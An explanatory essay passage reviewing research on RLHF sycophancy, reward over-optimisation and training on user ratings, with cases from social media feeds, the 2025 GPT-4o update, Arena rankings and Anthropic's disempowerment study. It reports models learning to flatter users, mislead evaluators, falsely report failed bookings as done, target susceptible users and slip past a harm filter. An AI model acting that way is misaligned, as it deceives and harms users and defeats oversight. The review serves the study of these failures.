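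They then used *best-of-N* selection to test whether the scores predicted behaviour. A model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This needs no further training, but increasing N has much the same effect as lowering β. If the assistant wrote ten drafts about muscle and fat and always sent the highest-scoring one, the user would get agreement 99.9 per cent of the time, because one agreeable draft among the ten would be enough.

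In the experiment, sycophancy rose with N on the questions where agreeable answers had scored higher, and fell with N on the others. This was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the answers. But the researchers had sorted the questions using answers that other models were instructed to write, so the result shows that the preference carries over to answers a model writes without such instructions.

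Differences between questions may explain why earlier findings conflict. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in some comparisons and lowered it in others. If reward models favour corrections on most questions and agreement on a large minority, overall sycophancy could rise or fall, depending on which questions researchers ask and how unsure the model was to begin with.

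Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the preference comes from raters who share the user's misconception and so think the agreeable answer is correct. This should happen most often when the rater and the user are the same person, so they expect models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions to be more sycophantic than models trained on other people's ratings. They haven't tested this. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-ups carries more risk of sycophancy than training on paid raters' choices.

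### Subtracting a penalty

The best remedy would be ratings without the bias, but Shapira and colleagues doubt that developers can usually get them. They propose changing the reward instead. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with it:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y).

They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It is

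λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's agreeable answers and m₀ is the same average over its corrective ones. For the muscle question, λ comes to 0.20, exactly the advantage that the raters gave to agreement, and the assistant goes back to agreeing half the time. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

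Going back to half the time still leaves the user with an even chance of hearing that muscle turns into fat. The method prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not reduce the original level. This is a serious limitation if, as Yang and colleagues found, most of a model's sycophancy is there before preference training starts.

A separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with a single λ for all of them. Either version needs a detector that identifies when a user holds a false belief and whether an answer endorses it. Users often only imply what they think, and an assistant can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers didn't train a model with their correction,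 but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a similar penalty made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward model correctly predicts what raters prefer. Real reward models make errors, and training favours answers whose scores are too high. If a developer repeatedly picks the highest-scoring of a thousand answers, some picks will deserve their scores and others will be overrated. The more strongly the developer selects for high scores, the more overrated answers get picked. This leads to *reward over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

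*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists some earlier cases. A program trained to play a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the same target because that scored points. A language model trained on a reward model fitted to votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer, lower-quality answers.

People can usually spot this kind of failure, just as they can see that a boat going in circles is not winning a race. Showing a sample of the new answers to fresh raters would expose it, unless those raters share the reward model's weakness. If the raters are impressed by confident statistics and the reward model scores them highly, training will make the answers more impressive, and the new ratings will seem to show that the assistant has improved.

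### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training could make a model more convincing to real people without making it more accurate. In one task, a small language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have right answers. For the stories, the right answer was the one chosen by several readers with no time limit, so it was a considered judgement.

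The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar stories, and the other from votes on Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its automatic tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

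They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers about the stories, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a story, with the full text in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for judging correctly.

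| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, even though the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators did make an effort, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but still failed the full set.

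When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story task had been close to impossible. The training program cut each story off after 482 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), while full stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without any of the story.

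A model in this position can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with Arena votes, the model picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time and made up reasons for its choice.

They then ran a corrected version with a newer model, the full stories and some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving the full stories to both the model and the reward model.

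According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. The argument has some merit, since people do rate answers on subjects they can't check. But the 2024 paper presents its set-up as ordinary RLHF and doesn't mention the missing stories. A developer who noticed that a reward model was scoring essays about a book without access to the text would fix the problem.

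The criticism is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming result has smaller problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if these problems explained most of the effect in programming, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

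On the safest reading, training makes answers more persuasive instead of more accurate when nothing in the reward depends on the truth. When the reward model has enough information to reward accuracy, being accurate may be the easier way to score well. It is unclear how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had also helped lead an experiment on a riskier source of ratings, a model's own users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this kind of feedback. Language models simulated the users, because exposing real people to the results would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

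The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It held conversations with the simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process with the updated model. They used four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy talk.** A user feels tempted to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug, and likes replies that encourage him.
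- **Booking.** The assistant tries to book a ticket or a table and the booking system fails. The user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Advice on an action.** A user is undecided about something risky. If he goes ahead, the simulation gives him a good experience, which can improve his later ratings.
- **Political questions.** A user's question gives away his opinion, and he likes strong agreement.

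Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It encouraged a recovering addict to use heroin before a stressful evening, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice conversations it played down risks, in one case to a transplant patient who was considering skipping his medication.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, and gave the model notes on each user's character and history. With just 2 per cent of users susceptible, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else sensible advice. It told a man described in its notes as gullible that his anger was his family's fault, but urged an otherwise identical man, described as independent, to look for the causes of his anger.

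The formula for the optimal policy helps to explain this because it applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the assistant knows about the user. If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, training can teach it to give a harmful reply to the 2 per cent of users who would reward it, even though the other 98 per cent would reject it. Training on paid raters' judgements is safer in this respect, since the assistant usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer and can only exploit weaknesses that raters share.

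### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added ordinary safety examples to the training data, making up as much as 75 per cent of it. This did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. A developer relying on those tests would have overestimated the model's safety.

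Even without the safety examples, the standard tests often showed little change after training on user feedback. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests didn't include the kind of user that set off the behaviour.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking a man who was worried about subtitles whether he really wanted a pass for a whole film festival. GPT-4o-mini mostly let this through, because such a question looks like good service to anyone who doesn't know the booking system is down.

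### What simulated users can't settle

The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model learns from such ratings, not how many real people would give them. Many people in distress might prefer a hard truth to encouragement, as Williams and colleagues accept for therapy conversations. They reply that the argument needs only a small susceptible minority, which is plausible. But an assistant would also need to recognise that minority, and real people give less obvious clues than a note describing them as gullible. When the researchers made the clues subtler, with half of users susceptible, the model sometimes had slightly more trouble telling the groups apart.

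The booking result depends least on assumptions about users' character. Anyone who can't see an error message may thank an assistant for a booking that doesn't exist, and nearly everyone would withdraw the thumbs-up once they got to the restaurant. The transplant patient is a harder case. He told the assistant that he felt wonderful after skipping a dose, because the simulation ended before his body could react.

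Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but Carroll's later work has weakened that evidence. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the Williams experiment on a model released in 2026. El and Zou (2025) also optimised models with simulated users in *Moloch's Bargain*, but their models competed for an audience.

The newer studies of manipulation test finished models. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-4o playing the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses human participants in the United States, Britain and India, and measures changes in what they believed and did about public policy, money and health. Neither design can separate the effect of user ratings from the rest of a model's training. To isolate that effect, a developer would have to compare copies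 of a current model from before and after training on user feedback, and include the users most likely to reward bad advice.

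## What happened when products were tuned to votes, clicks and thumbs-up?

Companies have used clicks, votes and thumbs-up ratings to tune products with hundreds of millions of users. In several well-documented cases, the metrics looked good but people objected to the results. These cases are harder to interpret than experiments because a company usually changes several things at once and rarely publishes what the same users thought later. Social media feeds have the longest record.

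### How a longer visit can be worth less

Social media platforms have far more posts than anyone can read, so they pick the ones each user is most likely to react to. They can record how long a user stays, but not whether the user was glad to have visited. They have therefore tended to treat longer visits as a sign that users were happier.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform tuned to user engagement to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping somebody would take them away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

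Their mathematical model gives each user two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and wants to close it once the posts stop being worth her time. The impulsive self only reacts to the post on the screen. If that post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the deliberate self would prefer. The model needs four quantities:

- v is what a post is worth to the deliberate self while she is still interested.
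- W is what she could get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each post, that she is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self.

For an average visit,

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the posts she reads while she is interested, and the second covers those she reads afterwards because she keeps getting hooked.

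Suppose each post is worth 2 to her while she is interested, the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.8. If no post hooks her, she reads five posts on average, with a net gain of 1 from each. The table shows what happens when the platform changes the feed.

| Feed | Posts read per visit | Benefit to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.875, p = 0) | 8 | 8 |
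| Harder to stop reading (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 10 | 0 |

Making the posts either more interesting or more compulsive lengthens her visit from five posts to eight, but her benefit is 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell these results apart. If the posts became any more compulsive than in the bottom row, her benefit from a visit would fall below zero and she would stop opening the app. The platform would see visit length rise steadily and then drop to zero.

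Posts that hook people aren't always bad for them. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also made each post worth 2.4 instead of 2, her benefit would rise from 5 to 6, because the extra enjoyment would outweigh reading one post too many on average.

The company running the platform in this model aims only to benefit its users, so a company could harm people this way without putting profit first. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self is right about what is good for the user, and Watson's objection to Frankfurt gives some reason to doubt that. They also assume that the user can foresee how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates how long she will scroll might keep opening the app even though the visits leave her worse off. The model shows that longer visits can be worth less to users, but finding out how often this happens requires data.

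### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as a reply, a retweet or a pause of at least two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that each person followed.

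Each participant then saw these tweets, about twenty in total, in random order. They described the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. When the tweets were political, participants preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm picked were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and participants felt worse about the other political side after reading the algorithm's choices. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed than with a feed of recent tweets.

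This is reasonable evidence that time on the site was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, but weaker evidence against the feed as a whole, which people liked about as well as the alternative.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant, using the ten tweets out of about twenty that the person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political sides than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets came from people on the other side. A user might well regret using such a feed for a year, even though she had chosen every tweet in it.

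Survey answers are an imperfect measure of reflective endorsement. Participants answered several questions about each tweet, so some may have been tired by the end. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Other research suggests that it matters which behaviour a platform counts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Accounts people followed tended to post things that matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values X's algorithm promoted leaned slightly the other way, at −0.15. This mismatch was clear for Democrats. For Republicans, it was close to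 zero and disappeared in a repeat of the study.

Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, while their replies had almost no relation to those values. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to disagree with a stranger may therefore see more posts like the stranger's. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on likes, reposts and replies come from only 149 people.

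A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is closer to a like than to an angry reply, because the user is at least expressing approval, so it might seem a safer signal to train on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI later said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

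By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users and the use of fresher data. OpenAI also added the ratings as an additional reward signal, which it considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

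OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeable answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 0.5 higher. With only the primary signal, the correction wins by 0.3. If the thumbs signal gets 40 per cent of the weight, the agreeable answer wins by

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.02.

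Training would enlarge that tiny lead. In the earlier example about muscle and fat, with β at 0.05, the assistant would agree 0.2 per cent of the time if trained on the primary signal alone, and 60 per cent of the time if the thumbs signal were added.

Before OpenAI released the update, most of its automated tests looked good, and people in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

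OpenAI was in a good position to know much of what it reported, including that it added the thumbs signal, got favourable trial results and released the model despite its testers' doubts. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy once all were combined. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

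Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, attributed the sycophancy to short-term feedback more confidently but gave no details of the training.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, guesses in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that the assistant learned to exploit it, because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise. He disagrees with colleagues who suspect that OpenAI wanted a flattering model and withdrew it only because people complained. He also wonders whether the update might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection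 and debate. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either of his suggestions.

One group of people responded well to the model in the trial, and a much larger group used it after the release. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone who pressed thumbs-up in the trial later regretted it, and some may have gone on liking the model. So the published evidence doesn't quite show that users liked the model at first and changed their minds after a few days.

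### The protest over losing GPT-4o

Other versions of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model. Many users protested. Some missed its warmth or its help with creative writing, and others compared losing it to losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

These users weren't asking for the April update, which had lasted only a few days, so their protest doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to withdraw it. It does raise the question of whether someone who has been attached to an assistant for months has endorsed it in a way that someone giving a quick thumbs-up has not.

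There is a good case that long-term users who preferred GPT-4o had thought their choice through. They had seen far more of the model than a rater sees in a single conversation, had plenty of time to notice its faults, and could compare it with GPT-5. Suppose a novelist has drafted a book with GPT-4o's help and finds that GPT-5 makes her dialogue flat. If she asks for GPT-4o back, it would be presumptuous to tell her that she hasn't thought about it enough, because she knows what she wants from the model and has tried both.

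The case is weaker when the assistant has helped create the attachment. Suppose a lonely man talks to GPT-4o every night because it always takes his side, and he gradually stops calling his friends. He will miss it badly when it goes, but that is weak evidence that it was good for him. He may even wish he didn't need it, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and still join the protest. In the two-selves model, too, the people who spend the most time on a product can gain the least from it.

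Losing GPT-4o may also have made people value it more, as with the coffee mugs and the old Coke, so the strength of their reaction isn't a reliable measure of how good it was.

Subscribers' continued choice of GPT-4o after its return is better evidence than the protest, because they had both models available. But the novelist and the lonely man would both have chosen GPT-4o. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask whether they would recommend the model to a friend in the same position, or whether they would still want it back after a few months without it. The researcher would also need a representative sample of users, since protesters select themselves.

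The protest suggests that many people's liking for GPT-4o was more than a first impression, but it doesn't show whether they would approve of the part it played in their lives.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Thumbs ratings come from people already using a product, while votes on Arena, called LMArena in 2025, help people decide which product to use. The site reveals the names of the two models after each vote and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking.

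Arena fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, but it scores each model instead of each answer. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead would win about 64 per cent of its contests against the other.

Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit led by researchers at Cohere, found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4 and that Google tested ten during the audit period. Cohere is an AI company with its own models on the site.

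A company that tests many variants will get a higher top score partly by luck. If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting fresh votes on that variant would correct the error. But if a variant came first because it was the best at charming voters, fresh votes probably wouldn't remove that advantage, because it would charm the new voters too.

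### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

People who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the one on Arena, and they quickly noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style. After Arena added the downloadable version to its ranking, Neowin reported that it came below months-old rivals, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

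Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences.

Meta did put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta had not pointed out that the results didn't apply to the model people could download.

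Anyone who chose Maverick because of its ranking had a clear grievance, but the voters may not have. They liked the lively answers, and the published results don't show that those answers were less accurate than the released model's plainer ones, so voters might have stood by their choice. The two versions may also have differed in more than style, so the fall in rank can't show exactly how much the emoji raised the ranking.

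### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena already had a way to estimate how much of a model's score came from presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had described it in August 2024. They added style to the usual formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style).

The difference in style covers the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, γ measures how much it helps an answer win. The method treats the difference in length as a proportion, so 20 extra tokens matter much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

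Suppose model A wins 60 per cent of its contests with model B, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between their scores. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that gap, the method predicts that A would win only about 54 per cent of contests if both models' answers were the same length.

With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length had a much larger effect than any formatting feature. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. The experimental version of Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking.

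Adjusting a ranking for length doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what people would endorse on reflection. If an answer is long because it is complete, subtracting the effect of length removes credit it deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledged they couldn't rule this out, because they had only observed which answers won and hadn't varied the length themselves.

Two newer studies suggest that this problem is real. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a similar French government site. When they adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured the models' abilities better. The researchers recommend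 publishing both rankings side by side.

Each feature had a modest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11 per cent, enough to turn an even contest into one of about 53 to 47. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17 per cent, though this is hard to classify as style or substance, since a writer may use more varied words because she has more to say.

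Bold text also made less difference when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. People may have stopped noticing the formatting as they got to know the models, which would fit the idea that surface appeal fades with use. But people chose whether to continue a conversation, so Zilinskas and colleagues don't claim that longer conversations caused the difference.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared ten models, the longer answer won 72 per cent of 999 decisive votes. Adjusting for style cut the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 365 points to 208, but barely changed the scores' correlation with the models' progress on benchmarks (0.73 before, 0.72 after). Ten models are too few to detect a small improvement in that correlation.

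Benchmarks are an imperfect check on votes because they mostly measure whether a model can solve set problems. A voter who asked how to word a difficult letter and chose the longer answer might later endorse that choice because the answer worked, or regret it because she had to cut most of the text. To find out, a site would have to ask her again after she had sent the letter.

### What Arena does now

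Arena tightened its rules after the dispute over Maverick. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that wants a public score shortly before releasing a model to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the model again. Companies can still test several variants anonymously. When they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should remove most of the advantage from luck.

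Arena's main text ranking appears to adjust for style by default, though its *Leaderboard Changelog* only implies this. In August 2025, Arena announced that its ranking of models that search the web would use unadjusted scores for the time being, because style had different effects there.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. The voters are already partway through a conversation, and their questions tend to be longer and harder. They favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena now adjusts for both biases.

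In June 2026, the site added a ranking for longer tasks that relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or correcting a mistake. This comes closer to measuring the results of using an answer than a vote between two answers does, but someone who downloads a spreadsheet still doesn't know whether its figures are right.

Measures of behaviour can also reward the wrong thing. One of Arena's scores depended on whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit, and a model that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the score on 30 September 2026 so that it also counts replies that needed no correction.

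## Do people later regret answers they rated highly?

Some people do regret answers they rated highly, at least when they find out that an answer was wrong. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people shopped with a chatbot's help. Those whose chatbot was trained on immediate ratings rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, then 2.65 once they knew what they had bought. Regret is much harder to observe in real conversations because, although they supply far more data, hardly anyone rates the same answer twice.

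### Conversations that could lead people astray

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often conversations lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment* and chose these three kinds because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

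Suppose a woman asks an AI for help with a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. The AI might wrongly tell her that the area is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a comment that misstates her view, and she might send it because she is short of time.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, which has this potential because the doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what she knows about her illness. Whether the visit harms her depends on whether the doctor acts in what she considers her best interest.

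To find out how common this is, they analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In a test set, more than 95 per cent of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

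Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships or lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. In some of these, users kept asking what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

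### Thumbs-up, except after regret

The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 per cent of them a thumbs-up. The table compares this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential, and of those in which the distortion seemed to have happened. Its frequencies come from the 1.5 million conversations.

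| What the conversation could distort | Frequency of severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The researchers judged whether a distortion had occurred from what users wrote in the same conversation. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or helped users write messages that they then sent to relatives, former partners or people they were dating. Many of these users then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Users usually give thumbs ratings immediately, but a user who comes back after sending the message gives something closer to a hindsight rating.

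In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe in elaborate plots, such as coordinated police surveillance. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept believing. This explains the exception in the table. Someone who has adopted a false belief has no reason to think less of the conversation that led to it. If a researcher asked her to rate it again a month later, she would probably give it another thumbs-up, because even after having time to think and living with the consequences, she still wouldn't know the fact that would change her mind.

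### Did anyone change their mind?

Anthropic's summary of the study describes a gap between how users perceive these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. However, the study didn't compare the same person's views at both times. The pleased users and the regretful users were different people in different conversations.

The low ratings after regret are also partly a result of how the researchers found those cases. They often counted an action as distorted because the user had written that she regretted it, and a user who has just written that is likely to press thumbs-down. This group would seldom include a user who sent Claude's message and got the reply she hoped for, or one who regretted sending it a week later and never went back to the chat.

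The ratings therefore can't show what share of satisfied users later felt regret. Signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers consider their figures a minimum. In that set, they found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a distorted value judgement, so the low ratings for that kind of distortion probably come from very few conversations.

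The above-baseline ratings are also uncertain because each applies to a whole conversation, and a user may have liked one part and disliked another. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People may also rate a conversation about their marriage more kindly than a failed attempt to fix a program, although the researchers found consistent patterns across topics, which is evidence against this.

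Timing may also have raised the ratings of conversations with disempowerment potential. The thumbs-up share of all ratings rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify, so these conversations would tend to come from months when ratings were higher overall. That could lift their thumbs-up share as much as about four percentage points above the baseline even if users were indifferent to disempowerment potential. The researchers describe no adjustment for this effect.

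Sharma and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, which seems safe. If users had noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, they should have rated those conversations clearly lower than average, and they didn't. A developer who relied on thumbs-down ratings to find these conversations would miss most of them.

### Does a reward model favour these answers?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model whose training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They then instructed a model to give disempowering answers and kept the 360 conversations in which it did so most often.

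Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 prompts, and Opus labelled whether each one supported disempowerment. Finally, the reward model picked the best answer from larger and larger samples of these answers (best-of-N selection).

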